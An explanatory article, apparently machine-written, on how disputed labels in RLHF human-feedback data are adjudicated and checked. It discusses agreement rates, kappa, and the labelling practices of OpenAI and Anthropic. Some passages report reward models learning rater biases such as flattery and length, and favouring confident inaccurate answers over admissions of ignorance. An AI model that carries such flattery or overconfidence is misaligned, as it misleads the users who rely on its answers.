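# How disputed labels are settled and sampled for checking in human-feedback data for AI

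## Human feedback, its errors and how they are measured

Human feedback consists of the judgements people make about AI outputs, such as which of two answers is better, how good an answer is on a scale from one to five, or whether a reply is safe. Many become training data, chiefly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that adjusts a language model towards responses people prefer. Developers use others as test sets to score finished models.

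People who judge the same output disagree fairly often, and they also make plain mistakes. An organisation that collects feedback at scale therefore needs rules for settling disputes and for how much of the work to check, and both depend on what a disagreement means.

A *label* is one person's recorded judgement on one item. A *rater* produces labels, and a *reviewer* checks other people's labels. In a *comparison*, the rater says which of two responses to the same prompt is better.

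### One comparison, from prompt to reward model

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, reproduce an item from a dataset publicly released by Anthropic. A user asks how to steal a car, the model replies that theft is illegal and risky, and the user says they don't care. The rater must then choose between two responses. Response A repeats that stealing cars is illegal and dangerous, then suggests an app such as Uber or Lyft. Response B repeats that it is illegal and adds that the law exists for a reason.

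*Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, describes how such an item reaches a rater and what happens to the answer. Developers prefer to have raters compare responses from the model they are currently training, or a close relative of it. The developer and the company that supplies the raters agree on written instructions, which are often long and cover many corner cases. The rater then answers on a scale, such as a five-point one from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Some early projects used an eight-point scale, which rules out ties. Before training, developers commonly reduce the answer to a binary signal, so a rater who found A barely better and one who found it far better contribute the same record. A small contract (about $500,000) might run for six weeks with weekly deliveries, and the buyer can expect to discard more of the early batches than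 of the later ones.

At some point in this process, someone checks the labels. A reviewer may recheck a share of them, known as the *QA sampling rate*. The organisation may mix in items for which it already has a trusted answer, called a *reference label* (often a gold label), and count how often a rater's label differs from it. Or it may give several raters the same items, called a *shared pool*, to see how often they agree.

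When the labels on an item conflict, *adjudication* turns them into a final decision. This can be done by vote, average, discussion or *escalation*, which means sending the item to more raters or to somebody more senior. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on label quality and interviewed ten researchers who had run or worked on labelling projects. They also count a decision to keep every label as adjudication. Three interviewees believed that some of their items were genuinely ambiguous but still needed a single label for each, because their later tasks required one. An item labelled by only one person has no conflicting labels, so it isn't adjudicated even if its label is wrong.

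The surviving label is used to train a *reward model*, a neural network that gives any response to a prompt a single score, r. Developers usually model the probability that people prefer response A to response B as 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead for A gives 73% and a three-point lead gives 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices more probable, which raises the score of the chosen response and lowers the score of the other. A mistaken label pushes both scores in the wrong direction. The developer then uses the reward model as a stand-in for the raters and trains the language model to write responses that score highly.

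A comparison in a test set does not go through these steps. Answers there are scored directly against the label, so a wrong label lowers the score of a good answer or raises the score of a bad one.

### Why two raters disagree

If two raters disagree on the car comparison, the disagreement could have at least four causes, all of which look the same in the data file.

One of the raters may have made a careless mistake, such as clicking on B when they preferred A, or skimming past the taxi app. Adjudication can correct these mistakes, but only if there is a second label to reveal them. If each of three raters is right 83% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right about 92% of the time.

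The instruction may have been unclear. Dsouza and Kovatchev asked their raters to judge "quality" and deliberately left the word undefined. A rater who reads it as usefulness will probably pick A, which at least gives the user some help, and a rater who reads it as firmness about crime may pick B. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists "helpful", "harmless" and "honest" among the words that cause this problem, because raters with the same values can still disagree about what the words cover. Spurthi Tallam, a software engineer, gives another example in the Hindustan Times: a public-service chatbot correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because the rules are right, and another fails it because a citizen who followed it would apply too late. Adjudication can settle that item, but it doesn't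 help with other items that have the same problem unless somebody also rewrites the instruction and rechecks the earlier batches.

Raters can also disagree because their tastes differ. Both raters understand the instruction and read with care, but one can't stand being lectured and the other finds the taxi suggestion flippant. Adjudication has no error to correct here, and a vote can make matters worse by hiding the split. If 60% of potential raters prefer A, a panel of three will choose A about 65% of the time, and a panel of 101 will choose it about 98% of the time. The larger panel makes the label more repeatable, but four in ten people still disagree with it. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) call this kind of disagreement signal rather than noise and argue that developers should record and use it. When raters disagree about priorities,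 such as whether a customer-service bot should offer a refund at once or try troubleshooting first, Tallam thinks the institution should decide, because a vote among contractors only hides a policy choice.

Finally, a rater may not have tried. Other raters will usually outvote someone who clicks at random, but only on shared items, so any labels that person gave alone stay in the data. The remedy is to find the rater and remove all of their labels, but careless raters are hard to identify. As *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) notes, researchers disagree on whether such raters look too random or too regular, and conscientious people sometimes fail attention checks for innocent reasons. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked raters' mouse movements as they read two responses, and suggests that abnormally fast reading could be a warning of careless work and repeated re-reading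 a sign of low confidence. However, reading less of a response was not associated with more disagreement in that dataset, so speed seems to justify checking a rater but not dismissing them.

Harvey and colleagues divide the causes slightly differently. They group slips and lack of effort under "error", and add *impossibility*, where the item lacks the information needed to decide, and *identity*, where the wrong kind of rater produced the label (for example, a language model answering a question about human preferences). Misdiagnosis can also leave raters unpaid. Harvey and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which managers treated all low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of people, although so much disagreement more likely pointed to ambiguous or impossible items.

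There is little direct evidence of how common each cause of disagreement is, and the best breakdown among these works concerns toxic language rather than preferences. In *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), raters answered detailed questions about what Reddit comments imply, then reviewed their disagreements on 47 English comments. Depending on the question, they attributed the mismatch to error on between 2% and 21% of comments. On others, they decided that the differing answers were all correct. Counting those together with original agreement and corrected errors, at least 72% of comments on every question involved no real dispute. Most of the rest involved different but defensible readings. The sample is small, it excludes comments on which raters had already split over the opening questions, and the raters were judging their own mistakes. Still, if errors make up even a roughly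 similar minority of disputes elsewhere, a pipeline that treats every dispute as an error will make many wrong corrections.

An item can be disputed when the question is asked one way and not when it is asked another. Dsouza and Kovatchev had 33 graduate students judge 720 of the Anthropic items in two formats, once by choosing between the responses and once by rating each response from one to five. Two students judged each item. Overall agreement was similar in the two formats, but the sets of strongly disputed items overlapped by only about a quarter. When an organisation escalates its disputed items, the question format therefore partly determines which items it escalates.

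### Agreement rate and Cohen's kappa

The *agreement rate* is the share of items on which two judgements match. Here is an invented example in which two raters judge the same 100 comparisons:

| | Rater 2 chose A | Rater 2 chose B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 chose A | 36 | 14 | 50 |
| Rater 1 chose B | 14 | 36 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 72 items. But two people who toss coins would agree on about 50, so some of the 72 is worth nothing. *Cohen's kappa* removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

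κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is calculated from how often each rater chose each option. Both raters chose A and B half the time each, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. With observed agreement of 0.72, κ = (0.72 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.44, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

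Kappa depends heavily on how often each rater chose each answer. If both raters had chosen A on 80 of the 100 items, chance agreement would be 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, and the same 72% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.125. An agreement rate therefore means little unless the reader also knows how lopsided the answers were.

Plain kappa treats every mismatch alike, which is wasteful on an ordered scale, where "A is better" against "tie" is a smaller conflict than "A is better" against "B is better". The *quadratic-weighted* form penalises each mismatch by the square of its distance on the scale:

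κ(weighted) = 1 − (average squared distance observed) / (average squared distance expected by chance)

If two pairs of raters use a three-point scale and each rater chooses A on 40 items, a tie on 20 and B on 40, the average squared distance expected by chance is 1.6 for both pairs.

| | Same answer | One step apart | Two steps apart | Plain kappa | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 64 | 32 | 4 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
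| Second pair | 64 | 8 | 28 | 0.44 | 0.25 |

The first pair mostly disagrees about whether there is a difference, while the second often disagrees about which response is better. The agreement rate and plain kappa cannot distinguish the two pairs.

Real preference data falls between these two. When Dsouza and Kovatchev let raters choose A, B or no preference, the two raters gave the same answer on 59% of items. On another 22%, one had a preference and the other had none, and on 19% they chose opposite responses. The weighted kappa was 0.40. When the scale also recorded how much better the chosen response was, the quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.43, compared with 0.48 for separate one-to-five ratings. The experiment therefore does not support the common belief that comparisons are more reliable. When the researchers dropped roughly the most disputed tenth of the items, kappa rose to about 0.7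 in both formats. They take this as a sign that the remaining data is of high quality. I would read less into it, because removing disagreements raises agreement whether or not the remaining labels are right.

Cohen's kappa applies to two raters. For larger groups, Kraus and Kroll recommend Fleiss' kappa when everyone rates every item and Krippendorff's alpha when they do not. There is no generally accepted threshold for a "good" value. Harvey and colleagues found project managers who pursued high agreement partly because outsiders expect it.

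### From agreement to accuracy

A developer would usually rather know the *error rate*, the share of labels that differ from the correct answer. Agreement gives some information about it. Suppose every two-way comparison has a right answer, each rater finds it with probability a, and the raters err independently. They agree when both are right, with probability a², or when both are wrong, with probability (1 − a)², since with two options two wrong answers must coincide. So:

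agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

If each rater is right with probability a, setting their agreement rate, a² + (1 − a)², to 0.72 gives a² − a + 0.14 = 0, and a = (1 + √0.44) / 2, or about 0.83. Two raters who agree on 72% of items would then each be wrong about one time in six. The equation also has a second solution, 0.17, because raters who are usually wrong can agree as often as raters who are usually right. Choosing 0.83 assumes that the raters are usually right. The two raters also don't need to be equally good. A reviewer who is right 95% of the time and a rater who is right 74% of the time also agree on about 72% of items, so a 28% mismatch with a reviewer is not the same as a 28% error rate.

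The first problem with the formula is that items differ in difficulty. If 44% of items are so easy that every rater gets them right and the other 56% are coin tosses, raters agree on all of the easy items and half of the rest. Agreement is again 72%, but average accuracy is now 72% as well. This is the lowest average accuracy possible at that level of agreement, as long as raters do no worse than a coin toss on any item. For raters from a common pool who err independently on each item, 72% agreement is therefore compatible with average accuracy anywhere between 72% and 83%.

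When raters share misconceptions, high agreement does not guarantee accurate labels. If all raters are right on 80% of items and all believe the same falsehood on each of the rest, they agree every time, but 20% of the labels are wrong.

Some items have no right answer. If a population divides 83 to 17 on every comparison, two people drawn from it will also agree 72% of the time. The formula would give a 17% error rate, even though neither person has made an error. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* describes a more extreme case, in which raters must score greetings and routine exchanges about which they have no real preference, and answer only because an answer is required. It recommends filtering such exchanges out of preference data or, where somebody must rate them, asking only whether the response is acceptable. For raters who do weigh an item and still can't decide, it recommends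 an "unsure" option that carries no penalty.

### Reliability and validity

Measurement theory distinguishes *reliability* from *validity*. A judgement is reliable if it repeats with another rater or on another day, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. Agreement between raters is evidence about reliability.

Kraus and Kroll retell a case of high reliability and poor validity from a 1999 paper by Potter and Levine-Donnerstein. Researchers at UCLA sorted television programmes into categories of violence and concentrated on getting their raters to agree. The raters did agree, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, and few viewers would accept that category as a description of either programme.

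The same thing can happen with the chatbot that left out the deadline. If five reviewers use a rubric that rewards correct statements but doesn't cover omissions, all five will pass the answer. Adding reviewers or raising the QA sampling rate would only confirm the result, since every new reviewer would apply the same rubric. In preference data, the shared fault may be an unwritten habit. Lambert lists preferences for long responses, flattery and good openings among the known biases. When raters share such a habit, they agree more often, and the reward model can learn the habit too.

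### How much studies disclose

To apply any of this to somebody else's data, a reader needs at least the agreement figure and the rule for disputes. Published research often supplies neither. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 papers from computational-linguistics conferences of 2024 and 2025 in which people judged long-form text such as summaries, dialogue and stories. Only 46% of the papers reported agreement between raters, and 17% said how many items the figure came from. About 30% explained how the researchers had resolved disagreements: 31 papers used a majority vote, 20 averaged the scores, 14 had the raters reach a consensus, 4 picked one of the labels and 13 did something else. Procedures to ensure the quality of the labels appeared in 22%. Mei and colleagues gave credit for any information at all, however thin, so these are generous counts.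 (A few of the gaps are harmless. A team that settles every item by discussion has less need of an agreement figure.)

The paper's own labels show how hard agreement figures can be to interpret. In the methods section, raters match the reference answers on 81% of yes-or-no questions, with a kappa of 0.51. If yes and no answers were equally common, 81% agreement would give a kappa of 0.62. The lower value implies chance agreement of roughly 61%, which would be expected if most of the answers were "no". Later in the paper, an example paragraph meant to show others how to report agreement gives figures of 73% and 0.54 for yes-or-no questions.

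Reporting of agreement may be improving from a low base. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao, 2020) cites a 2019 review in which 18% of 135 text-generation papers included an agreement analysis, and *LongEval* (2023) counted 12 of 44 papers on long-form summarisation (27%). The three surveys cover different kinds of paper, so the rise from 18% to 46% only suggests improvement.

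These are all academic evaluations, whose authors have good reason to describe their methods. Less is known about commercial preference data. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and a description of how it was collected.

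## OpenAI's summarisation and InstructGPT data: one label per comparison and a shared pool

Two early RLHF papers from OpenAI describe their labelling in unusual detail. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied much the same method to general requests and called the resulting models InstructGPT. Both teams collected a single label for most comparisons and had more than one person label a smaller shared set to check label quality.

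Recent reports from large developers seem to disclose less. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) is more than 200 pages long but has only one paragraph on crowd workers. It says they select preferred responses, evaluate safety and do adversarial testing, and it describes Anthropic's standards for pay and working conditions. It doesn't give the number of raters, an agreement rate or a QA sampling rate.

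*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of disclosure. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41, and OpenAI's fell by 14 points. The questions and the list of companies also changed between the two editions, so the size of any real decline is uncertain. Three of the 100 indicators cover the sources of newly commissioned human data, the instructions people received and their working conditions. None covers agreement between raters or the share of labels rechecked, so a company could score full marks without publishing the figures that Stiennon and colleagues published in 2020.

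### From the researchers' own labels to the shared pool

Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary as one they would judge good themselves, and hired raters because they couldn't make enough comparisons on their own. In a 2019 project by Ziegler and colleagues, the model had learned to write summaries that the raters liked but the researchers considered fairly poor. To avoid repeating this, Stiennon and colleagues measured quality mainly by how often the raters agreed with them.

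The researchers first compared many summaries themselves, then hired a few raters to do the same. After discussing disagreements with these raters, they wrote instructions for a larger group. The instructions list six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of importance, from capturing the essence of the post down to matching its style. They also include a warning that there are no hard rules for trading one quality against another.

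The team recruited new raters through Upwork, a freelancing platform, and two labelling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. During paid training, all the raters labelled summaries from the same set, and on some comparisons they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept raters who met a minimum standard for speed and agreement with the researchers, whose choices served as reference labels. Raters earned an hourly wage, so rushing did not increase their pay.

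In the main phase, a rater first read each summary without the original post and wrote down what they took it to mean. This exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post might have missed. The rater then read the post and recorded a choice on a nine-point scale, from confidence in one summary to confidence in the other.

About 10–20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, while most other comparisons went to only one rater. The team used the pool as a rough measure of each rater's quality and showed raters the cases where they had disagreed so they could improve.

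A pool of this size can identify a poor rater but not a slightly weak one. Someone who labels 1,000 comparisons will have 100–200 in the pool. If their true agreement rate with other raters is 72%, the 95% margin of error on the measured rate is about nine points either way with 100 comparisons and six with 200. That is usually enough to detect a rater whose true rate is 55%, but not to reliably distinguish 70% from 74%.

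The researchers occasionally did the raters' task themselves and used the results to set a confidence threshold for each rater. Labels above that threshold were expected to match the researchers' choices 80% of the time. Each rater needed a separate threshold because people use confidence scales differently. A cautious rater might reach 80% with any label that leans clearly to one side, while an overconfident rater might reach it only at the two ends of the scale.

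Throughout the project, raters could ask questions in a shared chat room, attend office hours and sometimes discuss disagreements with the researchers on video calls. The team kept good raters until the project ended and fired the weakest.

### What the agreement figures measure

Stiennon and colleagues report several agreement rates, which cover different people and different comparisons:

| People | Comparisons | Agreement |
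|---|---|---|
| Raters with researchers | Two summaries from the same basic model | 77% ± 2% |
| Researchers with each other | Two summaries from the same basic model | 73% ± 4% |
| Raters with researchers | Reward-model training data | 73% ± 3% |
| Raters with each other | Reward-model training data | 72% |
| Researchers with each other | Hardest type | about 65% |
| Researchers with each other | Easiest type | about 80% |
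| Researchers with each other | Cases they had discussed | about 95% |

The "basic model" is a supervised baseline, trained only to imitate summaries written by people. The team took its main figures from this subset because it had the most labels from researchers.

Raters matched researchers four points more often than researchers matched each other, but the margins are one standard error each, so the gap could easily be chance. It is safer to conclude that researchers disagreed with raters about as often as with each other. The team also left out comparisons on which either person had expressed indifference, which makes agreement look higher than it would across all comparisons.

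Agreement between raters and researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the best raters on the easiest. The hardest comparisons were between two varied samples from one model already trained with reinforcement learning. The easiest were between a supervised baseline's summary and the one the Reddit user wrote for their own post. About 13% of the training comparisons were of the hardest type. If a project collects more of these as its model improves, agreement can fall even if the raters don't change.

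Stiennon and colleagues describe a difficult comparison. A woman writes that she is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. Her mother left when she was 14, she is afraid of crying in front of her future mother-in-law, and her bridal party is causing trouble. Summary A says she has doubts about trying on dresses and about the bridal party. Summary B mentions only the crying and the risk of offending the mother-in-law. The researchers consider A inaccurate, because the woman never explicitly expresses doubts about trying on dresses, but B leaves out the gist of the post. Four raters chose A and three chose B. If four in seven of all raters would choose A, a panel of three would choose it about 61% of the time, so extra votes would do little to settle the item.

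Researchers agreed 95% of the time after discussion. This rate cannot be compared with the other rates, because the judgements were no longer independent.

### What three votes add

For the shared comparisons that had enough labels, Stiennon and colleagues took the most common answer among three raters. Agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77%.

That is close to what independent errors would produce. As calculated earlier, agreement of 72% then implies that each rater is right about 83% of the time, if all comparisons are equally difficult. A three-person vote is right when all three raters are right or exactly two are:

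0.83³ + 3 × 0.83² × 0.17 = 0.92

The researcher who checks the vote also makes mistakes. If the researcher is right 83% of the time too, the vote and the researcher agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.92 × 0.83 + 0.08 × 0.17 = 0.78

The formula therefore predicts 78%, and the observed figure is 77%. If the researchers never made mistakes, a single rater would be right 72% of the time and a three-person vote about 81% of the time, which is further from the observed figure. Neither comparison is precise, because most of the neighbouring figures have standard errors of two to four points.

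Variation in difficulty could explain the missing percentage point. If raters agreed 85% of the time on 35% of the comparisons and 65% of the time on the rest, overall agreement would still be 72%, but three votes would raise agreement with a researcher to about 77%.

The improvement does not show that the majority was correct, because a population that split 83 to 17 on every comparison, with no right answer, would produce the same 78%.

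Further votes add less. Under the same assumptions, five votes would raise agreement with a researcher to 81%, and no number of votes could raise it above 83%, because the comparison is still with one person's judgement.

### More comparisons or more votes

Given this result, the team could have bought three labels for every comparison. It usually bought one, in order to cover as many comparisons as possible. Here is how a budget of 60,000 labels would divide under the independent-error assumptions:

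| | One label each | Three labels each |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons covered | 60,000 | 20,000 |
| Right final labels | 49,900 | 18,500 |
| Wrong final labels | 10,100 | 1,500 |
| Right minus wrong | 39,800 | 17,000 |

Single labels produce nearly seven times as many mistakes. But a reward model learns from patterns across many comparisons, where wrong labels offset right ones, and single labels leave a much larger surplus of right labels over wrong ones. The surplus is only a rough guide, since it ignores which comparisons are mislabelled.

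Stiennon and colleagues also found that, between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons, each doubling raised the reward model's accuracy on held-back labels by about 1.1 percentage points. Going from 20,000 to 60,000 comparisons is about 1.6 doublings, which would add about 1.7 points. Cleaner labels on the 20,000 would have to add more than that to be the better use of the budget. The experiment doesn't show whether they would, because it varied the number of comparisons and the size of the model but not the number of votes per comparison.

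The case for single labels was especially strong here because new comparisons required almost nothing except the rater's time. The team had 123,169 Reddit posts after filtering, and its models could write as many summaries as it wanted. A project with only a few hundred expert-written problems can't as easily add items instead of votes. Extra votes are also more useful in a test set, where each wrong label directly gives a model the wrong mark.

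A team that wants the majority of three labels can buy two and add a third only when the first two differ. With raters who agree 72% of the time, this takes an average of 2.28 labels per comparison. If the choice has only two options, the decisions are the same as with three votes.

### Why removing weaker labels did not help

Stiennon and colleagues tried dropping labels below each rater's confidence threshold from the training data. These labels were less useful than confident ones, but the reward model was more accurate with them. Leaving out raters with lower agreement didn't help either.

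A plausible explanation is that even weak labels were usually correct. A labeller who is right 65% of the time still supplies nearly two right labels for every wrong one. Dropping their work removes the right labels along with the wrong ones, and loses comparisons that nobody else has judged. Low-confidence labels are probably also more likely to come from close comparisons, and a reward model needs some of those to learn fine distinctions.

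This result applies to raters who had already passed a training period, in a project that fired its weakest workers, so it doesn't show that a developer can safely keep labels from people who click at random. The team also measured improvement by how well the reward model predicted raters' choices. If all the raters shared a bad habit, a reward model that learned it would score better on this measure.

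The team also used the confidence thresholds when choosing between candidate reward models, testing them only on labels above the thresholds. Noisy labels could still help in training, where there were tens of thousands of them, but in a test they would have made it harder to see which candidate was better.

### Watching for drift

Raters can change their standards as they gain experience, and a group's average standard can change when new people join. Stiennon and colleagues call this *labeler drift*. It could make a newer model look better or worse than an older one when only the rating standard had changed.

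To detect changes in raters' standards, the team included comparisons between a supervised baseline's summary and the Reddit user's own in most batches, and recorded how often raters preferred each source. For example, if raters preferred the user's summary 60% of the time in one batch and 75% in a later one, and neither the baseline nor the selection of posts had changed, the raters' standards probably had. The actual rate stayed roughly constant, apart from what the team regarded as noise.

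The check took little extra work because its labels also served as training data. About a third of the training comparisons set a supervised model's summary against the user's. But those comparisons involved six supervised models, which the team had trained at different stages. When one model replaced another, a change in the preference rate could have come from the summaries, so the check works best while the supervised model stays the same.

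A steady rate can also hide some kinds of drift. If half the raters become stricter about accuracy and half become more lenient, the average may not move. A change in how raters treat some other fault will go unnoticed if both sources have that fault equally often. When the rate does move, somebody still has to find out why, because raters will also choose differently after learning from feedback.

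### InstructGPT and its held-out raters

Ouyang and colleagues went beyond summaries to cover almost any request that OpenAI's customers submitted to its models, including requests on sensitive subjects. They hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, selecting them with a four-part test. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked responses by quality, wrote their own answers to sensitive requests, and listed the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

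The researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own and graded the written answers out of seven. They aimed for 75% agreement on both flags and rankings and an average grade of six, but these were soft cutoffs, and the final selection was subjective. Researchers in the summarisation project had agreed with each other 73% of the time, so a cutoff much above 75% might well have excluded some of the researchers, although the tasks were different.

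Raters ranked between four and nine responses to each request, with ties allowed. A ranking of four contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so each comparison took much less work to collect. However, one mistake could affect many comparisons. For example, a rater who put the best of nine responses last would reverse eight. Pairs from one ranking are also far from independent. When the team shuffled the pairs from all rankings together for training, the reward model overfitted, learning peculiarities of the training data that did not carry over to new data. The team solved this by processing all the pairs from a ranking together.

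Most comparisons again had a label from only one contractor, and this time the stated reason was cost. Ouyang and colleagues list this as a limitation, since additional labels would have shown where contractors disagreed. They also doubt that the average preference is always the right target. They suggest that raters from a minority group might deserve more weight when a text mainly affects that group.

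The contractors who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% ± 1.5% of the time. Held-out contractors from the same vendors, who took no screening test and produced no training data, agreed with each other 77.3% ± 1.3% of the time.

The difference is probably too large to be due to chance, but it doesn't show that the unscreened raters were better. The screening test selected raters for agreement with researchers and sensitivity to different groups, and people can do well on both without agreeing more with each other. The screened and unscreened raters may also have judged comparisons of different difficulty.

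OpenAI used the held-out group to test whether InstructGPT had merely learned the tastes of the people who trained it. The group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, OpenAI's earlier model, at about the same rate as the training raters did. Ouyang and colleagues also divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for raters whose labels they had trained on. Most of what the reward models had learned therefore carried over to other raters, at least to those recruited in the same way. The raters were mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia, so neither test shows how well the models would suit a broader population.

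A reward model that predicts raters' labels 72.4% of the time is about as accurate as another rater, since raters agree with each other 72.6% of the time. At that level of agreement, a model that always picked the response most raters prefer would match individual labels between about 73% and 84% of the time, the same range calculated earlier for raters' accuracy, so the reward model may or may not have room to improve.

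The InstructGPT team first asked raters whether an output was potentially harmful, but this required too much speculation about how somebody might use it. The team replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether the output contained violent content or denigrated a protected group. The instructions also changed in other ways during the project, so labels from different periods may reflect different standards even if each rater applied the instructions consistently. Raters put helpfulness first when labelling the training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so a label could be correct in one set and wrong in the other.

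Instructions can also lead raters to share a fault. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that the result could not be predicted accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this habit of hedging came partly from their instruction to reward humility about uncertain claims. As with the rubric that ignored omissions, having more raters label each comparison would not have exposed the problem.

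## Anthropic's HH-RLHF: no filtering on label quality, and what later audits found

While OpenAI tested its raters against its researchers, Anthropic chose its raters for a similar project in 2022 mainly by reading what they wrote. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting dataset, HH-RLHF, which contains about 160,000 comparisons of how helpful or harmless two responses are. Anthropic released it publicly, and other researchers have since used it to train reward models and to test methods for finding bad labels. Their estimates of the share of wrong labels range from about 16% to 39%.

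### Choosing raters by their writing

A rater chatted with one of Anthropic's language models and saw two possible responses at each of the model's turns. In the helpfulness task, the rater asked for help and picked the more helpful and honest response. In the harmlessness task, the rater tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response, so the other one counts as better. A rater who forgot which task they were doing would label the responses the wrong way round. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons, each labelled by one person.

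Bai and colleagues largely left raters to decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They began with workers in the United States who held a "master" qualification on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The team assessed only the roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data, mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were. Those who did well became a standing group of raters. The team also hired people through Upwork after similarly light vetting. It banned a few workers for very poor data, but did not screen raters by how often their choices matched a researcher's.

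The researchers guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also judge responses well, and writing was easier to spot-check than choices between responses. They also hoped that a large, varied dataset would be about as useful for the effort as a smaller one with more checking, partly through the "wisdom of the crowd".

The crowd was small, though, so the variety came more from the conversations than from the people judging them. If 20 people supplied 80% of the first 86,000 comparisons, each labelled about 3,400 on average, and one person's misunderstanding could have affected thousands of labels.

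The team did apply one filter to the labels. Raters recorded how strongly they preferred a response, and the team dropped comparisons with the weakest stated preference and weighted the rest equally. Stiennon and colleagues, by contrast, had found that low-confidence labels were worth keeping.

The raters also shared a tendency to prefer responses containing web addresses that did not work. The team had told them that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to check many facts. A reward model trained on their labels scored a confident but inaccurate account of US presidential elections much higher than a response that admitted not knowing. This result may have another cause, because researchers wrote both responses by hand and the reward model had trained only on responses written by models.

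### What 63% agreement allows

Bai and colleagues later compared their own choices with the raters' and found that they agreed on only about 63% of comparisons. If both groups picked each position about half the time, Cohen's kappa is 0.26. On the same assumption, the 72% agreement among OpenAI's summarisation raters gives a kappa of 0.44.

If the researchers never made mistakes, the raters' error rate would be 37%. If researchers and raters were equally accurate and made mistakes independently, the formula from the first section gives:

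a² + (1 − a)² = 0.63, so a = (1 + √0.26) / 2 = 0.755

The error rate would then be about 25%. In one intermediate case, researchers would be right 83% of the time and raters about 70%.

These error rates are too high if some of the mismatches were differences of taste rather than mistakes. The sample was also small, at about 320 comparisons, so the 95% margin of error is roughly five points, giving ranges of 32–42% and 20–30% for the two estimates. The researchers suspected that the sample was unrepresentative because their reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set. However, the sample came from data that excluded the weakest preferences, so raters who admitted to being almost indifferent can't explain the mismatches.

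One result supports Anthropic's preference for volume over checking. The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did, even though Anthropic had trained it to predict the raters' choices. This is possible because the raters' random mistakes partly cancel out in training.

### Later estimates of the error rate

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, needed clean labels to test a method for directing human effort towards doubtful comparisons. They trained a reward model on all the human labels, then flipped every label where the model scored the rejected response higher. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in OpenAI's summarisation data. The share flipped depends on the reward model as well as the labels, since it would be zero if the model had memorised its training data and about half if it had learned nothing.

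Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, choose the better response in 76,256 training comparisons, four times each. In 27% of them, GPT-4 chose the response the human rater had rejected at least three times. GPT-4 was told to weigh helpfulness and harmlessness equally, whereas each rater had judged only one of them. The prompt template also always put the human's choice first, so the 27% figure would be skewed if GPT-4 tended to favour either position. Only 0.8% of the comparisons had identical responses or an empty one, faults that anyone can confirm without giving an opinion.

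GPT-4's choices differed from the raters' labels more often when the responses came from better models. In the helpfulness test data, they differed from 23% of labels on responses from Anthropic's earliest model and 42% on responses from later models trained with reinforcement learning. Stiennon and colleagues found that people, too, disagreed most about responses from a model trained with reinforcement learning. Some of the rise may therefore be due to responses being closer in quality rather than to worse raters.

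The highest estimate comes from Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. They used Cleanlab, a software library that looks for labels to which a trained classifier assigns a low probability, and it flagged 125,334 of 321,600 samples, or 39%. The number of samples is exactly twice the 160,800 comparisons in the public training set, so Cleanlab probably assessed each response separately as good or bad.

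That would inflate the estimate, because the better of two responses can still be poor. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the two responses are independent, and raters always choose the better one. A quarter of the chosen responses would then fall below 0.5, and a quarter of the rejected ones would be above it. A classifier given only one response at a time could flag a quarter of the labels even though every comparison was correct. Results for the other datasets in the same analysis fit this explanation. Cleanlab flagged 48% of SHP, whose comparisons are derived from Reddit votes, but only 1–6% of three datasets that grade individual responses.

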